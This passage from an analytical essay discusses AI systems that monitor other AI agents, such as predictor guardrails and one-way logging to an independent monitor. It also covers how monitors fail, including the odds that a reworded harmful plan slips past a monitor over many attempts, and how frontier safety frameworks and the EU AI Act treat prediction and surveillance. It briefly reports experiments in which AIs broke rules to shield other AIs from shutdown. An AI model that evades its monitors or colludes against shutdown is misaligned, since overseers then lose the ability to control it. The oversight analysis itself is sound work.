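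Reversibility matters because all these numbers are guesses. Suppose there is a 25% chance that *p* is 42% and a 75% chance that it is 2%. The average is still 12%, so the watcher still helps on average. But there is a 75% chance that it would raise the total risk, from 2% to about 3.3%. If people discovered this after ten years and could dismantle the watcher, they would avoid about nine-tenths of that increase. They could not dismantle a watcher like Goertzel's nanny, so they would face the whole increase.

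They might never discover it, though. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the watcher had stopped every plot or that there had been none to stop. Plotters could also try to use an off switch, so making the watcher easier to dismantle might lower *r* as well as *q*.

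### AI that monitors other AI

An AI that monitors only other AI agents would not need cameras in people's homes. Companies already use AI to check records of what their agents have done. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose using LawZero's predictor as a guardrail to check important actions before they happen.

In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. Other software compares those estimates with limits that people have set in advance. It can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person, or switch to a safe fallback. A one-way channel sends a separate monitor a record of everything the agent does, so the agent can't change the monitor's findings. The monitor reports to someone outside the agent's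 control. Lu and Bengio report no trial of this design.

A company that can't tell whether its agent is honest could use a predictor as a guardrail, but it would then have to rely on the predictor's estimates of what the agent's actions would do. This helps only if the company has more reason to trust the predictor than the agent. It might, because LawZero's training is meant to keep the predictor from favoring any outcome, and forecasting an action's effects is a narrower job than running a business. But the predictor would need to understand the agent's plans, so a very capable agent would need a very capable predictor.

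Monitors can fail too, so someone has to check them. Lu and Bengio note that the next layer of safeguards can have to check an AI and its existing safeguards together as one system. This could go on forever unless the last layer is simple enough for people to check themselves. Each layer can leave less for the next one to check. For example, if agents took a million actions a day and the monitor flagged 100, a few people could examine those and a random sample of the rest. They would probably still miss a very rare failure among the actions the monitor had approved.

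### What independence would require

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions, and a monitor whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's misses 1% of those attempts. One harmful action will then get through in every 100,000 actions. A monitor that is a copy of the agent's model may accept the same bad arguments as the agent. If it misses half the attempts, one harmful action will get through in every 2,000 actions, 50 times as many.

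A company would need to train the monitor differently from the agent, ideally starting with another developer's model, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. The monitor would also need independent evidence of what happened, since the agent could falsify its account. The two should have no private way to communicate, and the company should not reward the monitor when the agent finishes a task. The people who receive the monitor's warnings should not lose their bonuses if they delay a product.

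A monitor probably can't be completely independent of the agent it watches, because most models learn from much of the same human text. Bengio has described experiments in which AIs broke rules to protect other AIs from shutdown, so a monitor might even help the agent avoid control. Lu and Bengio ask only for "partially independent" controls of different kinds. A fixed spending limit, for example, shares few weaknesses with a language model.

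Even an independent monitor can fail if the agent gets many attempts. Suppose each rewording of a harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, independently of the others. An agent allowed three attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, and one allowed 100 would succeed about 63%. Asking the agent for a new plan after a rejection is therefore risky unless the company limits the number of attempts. After the monitor rejects two or three plans, a person should find out what the agent is trying to do.

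### The power to block

A monitor that can only block actions is much less dangerous than one that can start them. If a block-only monitor wrongly approves a harmful action, the result is usually no worse than having no monitor, provided that people have kept their other checks. If it wrongly blocks a harmless action, the company loses time. A monitor that could seize computers or arrest programmers could itself cause new disasters. Limiting a monitor to blocking actions therefore keeps *q* low in the earlier comparison.

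Blocking can still do serious harm when people need something to happen quickly. A monitor at a power company might block the command that would prevent a blackout. The safe fallback, such as halting every payment at a bank, can also have large effects, so people need to choose it carefully in advance.

A monitor that blocks often enough can also steer outcomes. If an agent proposes ten budgets and the monitor rejects nine, the monitor has in effect chosen the budget. If it blocked every investigation of one minister, it would be protecting him without proposing any action itself. To limit this, the company could require the monitor to give a specific reason for each refusal and have people look for patterns across thousands of refusals.

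The guardrail's other main limitation is that it protects only against agents whose developers install it. Turchin and colleagues call this a local solution, because it doesn't stop a dangerous AI built elsewhere. One of the global solutions they discuss is a network of AIs that police one another so that none can take over. This would avoid giving one AI all the power, but the AIs might fail in the same way or cooperate against people. Making every developer in the world install a guardrail would require an authority that could inspect all of them, which would bring back many of the dangers of Turchin's AI police.

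## How do laws and safety frameworks treat these abilities?

No authority inspects every AI developer, but the largest developers publish rules for their own most advanced models, and the European Union has binding law. None of the main documents lists prediction or mass monitoring as a catastrophic danger in its own right. They mostly treat surveillance as a threat to people's rights and attribute loss of control to autonomous or deceptive models, so they can fail to cover a predictor that officials simply obey.

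### What the developers list

In a safety framework, a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

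OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second document, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian law. The other main frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They overlap a good deal:

| Framework | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Misalignment or loss of control |
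|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under research |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a similar list. It covers weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and manipulation.

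Monitoring appears in these documents mainly as a safeguard. Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI searches the logs of all critical development work for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead.

The closest match to the national alert system is Anthropic's category for AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, and later perhaps in governments. But the category also requires a moderate capacity for pursuing goals autonomously and for subterfuge, so an honest predictor would not qualify even if a ministry depended on it heavily. Google similarly looks for models that understand their situation well enough to get round basic oversight. OpenAI's tiers for loss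 of control rise with a model's autonomy and its ability to evade monitoring.

These lists can change. In 2025 OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. But its later framework for European and Californian law includes harmful manipulation, which the EU's code names as a risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so a danger that companies leave out may be missing from the laws too.

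### Forecasting in the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. It lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as risks, but not surveillance.

The code mentions forecasting only as a possible source of risk, in the phrase "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Other possible sources include limited human oversight and access to critical infrastructure. The code also gives privacy and concentration of power as examples of risks developers should consider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess the four named risks and are expected to look for others.

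A developer that sold a model to the ministry might therefore have to consider whether the alert system would concentrate power. The dangers of a trusted predictor probably fit better here than anywhere else in these documents. But developers have more freedom to decide whether such a risk is serious than they do with the four named risks.

The chapter also applies only to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A country could use a specialised predictor trained with a hundredth of that number to direct all its police forces, and the chapter would not apply.

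The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which advises governments but is not binding, also has no separate section on surveillance. It covers loss of control under malfunctions and automation bias under risks to human autonomy.

### Predicting crime under the AI Act

The AI Act deals with prediction and surveillance more directly by banning particular uses. It forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means using software to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, movements or finances.

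Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If officers know that Karim bought explosives, they can use the alert system to help judge whether he is involved in a plot. They can't investigate him just because the system links his age, address and spending habits to violence.

Much depends on the word "solely". Suppose one person in 1,000 does something each month that the ministry calls suspicious, such as buying a large amount of fertiliser. In a country of 100 million, the ministry could claim a factual reason to score 100,000 people each month. A court might well reject that claim, because buying fertiliser isn't directly linked to a crime, but somebody would first have to bring a case.

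The ban also generally doesn't cover software that forecasts where burglaries will happen without profiling anyone, or tools that check suspicious transactions for fraud by companies.

### Watching faces in public

The Act's other main restriction concerns real-time remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on live street cameras against a list. Police may not do this in public places except for three purposes:

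- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, national law has to allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They can't make a decision that harms someone based solely on the system's output. These rules protect strongly against the first version of the alert system, which watched everyone all the time, but less against searches of recorded footage, which the Act lets police do under looser conditions.

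The Act classifies many other police and welfare uses as high-risk. Once the relevant rules take effect, these systems will need risk management and human oversight. A human overseer may still approve nearly everything, as officers do when they fear blame for a missed attack.

### National security and enforcement

None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Act still covers a national security system that also looks for ordinary benefit fraud. The ministry could avoid this by running two copies, one for the fraud office and one for the security service. The second copy would be exempt from the Act, though national constitutions and human rights treaties would still apply to it.

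The bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine offenders since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could exempt a ministry while the ministry's supplier still faced fines.

### Red lines and usage rules

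Campaigners want some of these limits to apply worldwide. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding prohibitions by the end of 2026. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Early press reports on the campaign for AI red lines, such as Jackson's (2025) *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, included mass surveillance among the examples. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* (CIVICUS Lens) explains that the campaign offers examples and leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats. It puts mass surveillance among the limits on how people may use AI, alongside social scoring and nuclear command, on which some governments have already made political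 promises.

Rights organisations classify surveillance in much the same way. GPD (2026) groups biometric mass surveillance with predictive policing and social scoring, and argues that they "undermine autonomy and reduce individuals to objects of control". The harm it describes falls on the people being watched, whether or not anyone can still control the system.

Companies' usage rules already forbid some surveillance, though they make exceptions for governments. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit real-time facial recognition for the police and crime prediction based solely on profiling, in wording close to the AI Act's. They also prohibit national security and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

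Anthropic's usage policy prohibits predictive policing and tracking people without their consent. Since 2024 Anthropic has been willing to let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its ban on domestic surveillance. In February 2025, by contrast, Google dropped a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

A usage rule works only to the extent that the company is willing to lose a customer over it. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense showed that losing a customer can be expensive and that the customer can go elsewhere. A government can also run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company can see how the model is used.

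### Why a trusted predictor can fall between the rules

Suppose the alert system is honest, has no goals, and has become so important that officials don't dare switch it off. Officials have passively lost control, but this doesn't meet the definition of loss of control used by OpenAI or the EU's code, because they can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

Rights law doesn't fully cover the situation either. One court might let the ministry connect the system to phone records as a proportionate response to terrorism, and another might approve bank records for the same reason. After 20 such decisions, the ministry could have a picture of almost everyone's life without anyone having decided that it should.

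These documents also measure harm in a way that leaves out slow disasters. The systemic risks in OpenAI's framework include those that would contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed more than $1 billion, but through hundreds of thousands of separate debts. The scheme would be hard to call a single incident even if an advanced AI had run it.

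### The case for leaving prediction off the list

There are good reasons not to call prediction a catastrophic ability. OpenAI tracks an ability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Monitoring meets some of these conditions better than it meets others.

A path from monitoring to catastrophe is plausible, and the low cost of identifying anonymous writers is arguably new. A surveillance state would develop slowly but might be impossible to remedy. Measurability is probably the hardest condition to meet, because researchers can measure how well a model forecasts, but forecasting skill is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do. A threshold based on that skill would have missed Robodebt, which predicted nothing well. It would have caught the AIs that roughly matched superforecasters in 2026, even though they didn't give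 anyone power over a population.

Holding prediction and monitoring systems to the safety standards for models that can help build biological weapons would also restrict many useful systems. Software that detects an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases and warns of a new disease works much like software that detects an unusual cluster of phone calls among dissidents. Google's flood forecasts warn people in dozens of countries up to a week ahead. Under those standards, some useful systems would arrive late or not at all, and people would die in floods and epidemics that someone could have predicted.

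Long lists also weaken the rules for everything on them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the AI Act's threshold. They wanted the European Commission to keep the duties focused on risks specific to the most advanced models.

Rights law can also apply much earlier than a catastrophe framework. If the alert system wrongly freezes a woman's account, she can go to court the same week without having to show that the system could cause a catastrophe.

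### The case against the division

Rights law works best when the government obeys its courts. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester. Police had used facial recognition to find and arrest him in the Moscow metro. By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the treaty that gives the court its authority. A ruler who wants to use monitoring to escape every check on his power can also ignore judges, so a limit that depends on them fails in the worst case. The exemption for national security adds to the problem, because a system presented as a way to stop terrorists is the kind most likely to get the power to act.

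OpenAI's measure of severity also leaves out the main political danger, a permanent tyranny. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tyranny that kept its people alive and its economy growing might never reach either threshold.

These objections don't require a limit on forecasting skill. A better threshold would depend on how much authority people had given a system and how hard it would be to take back. It might apply once a system could freeze more than 1,000 accounts a day without an officer's approval, or once replacing it would take more than a month. A flood warning that people can ignore would stay below this threshold, but the later versions of the alert system would be far above it. Anthropic has set a partial precedent by calling its own limits "capability or usage" thresholds and taking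 into account how heavily people rely on a system.

Developers couldn't apply this threshold on their own, because they often don't know what powers a customer has given their model. The ministry would have to report those powers, and an outside body would have to check the report. A security service would probably claim an exemption from these requirements as well.
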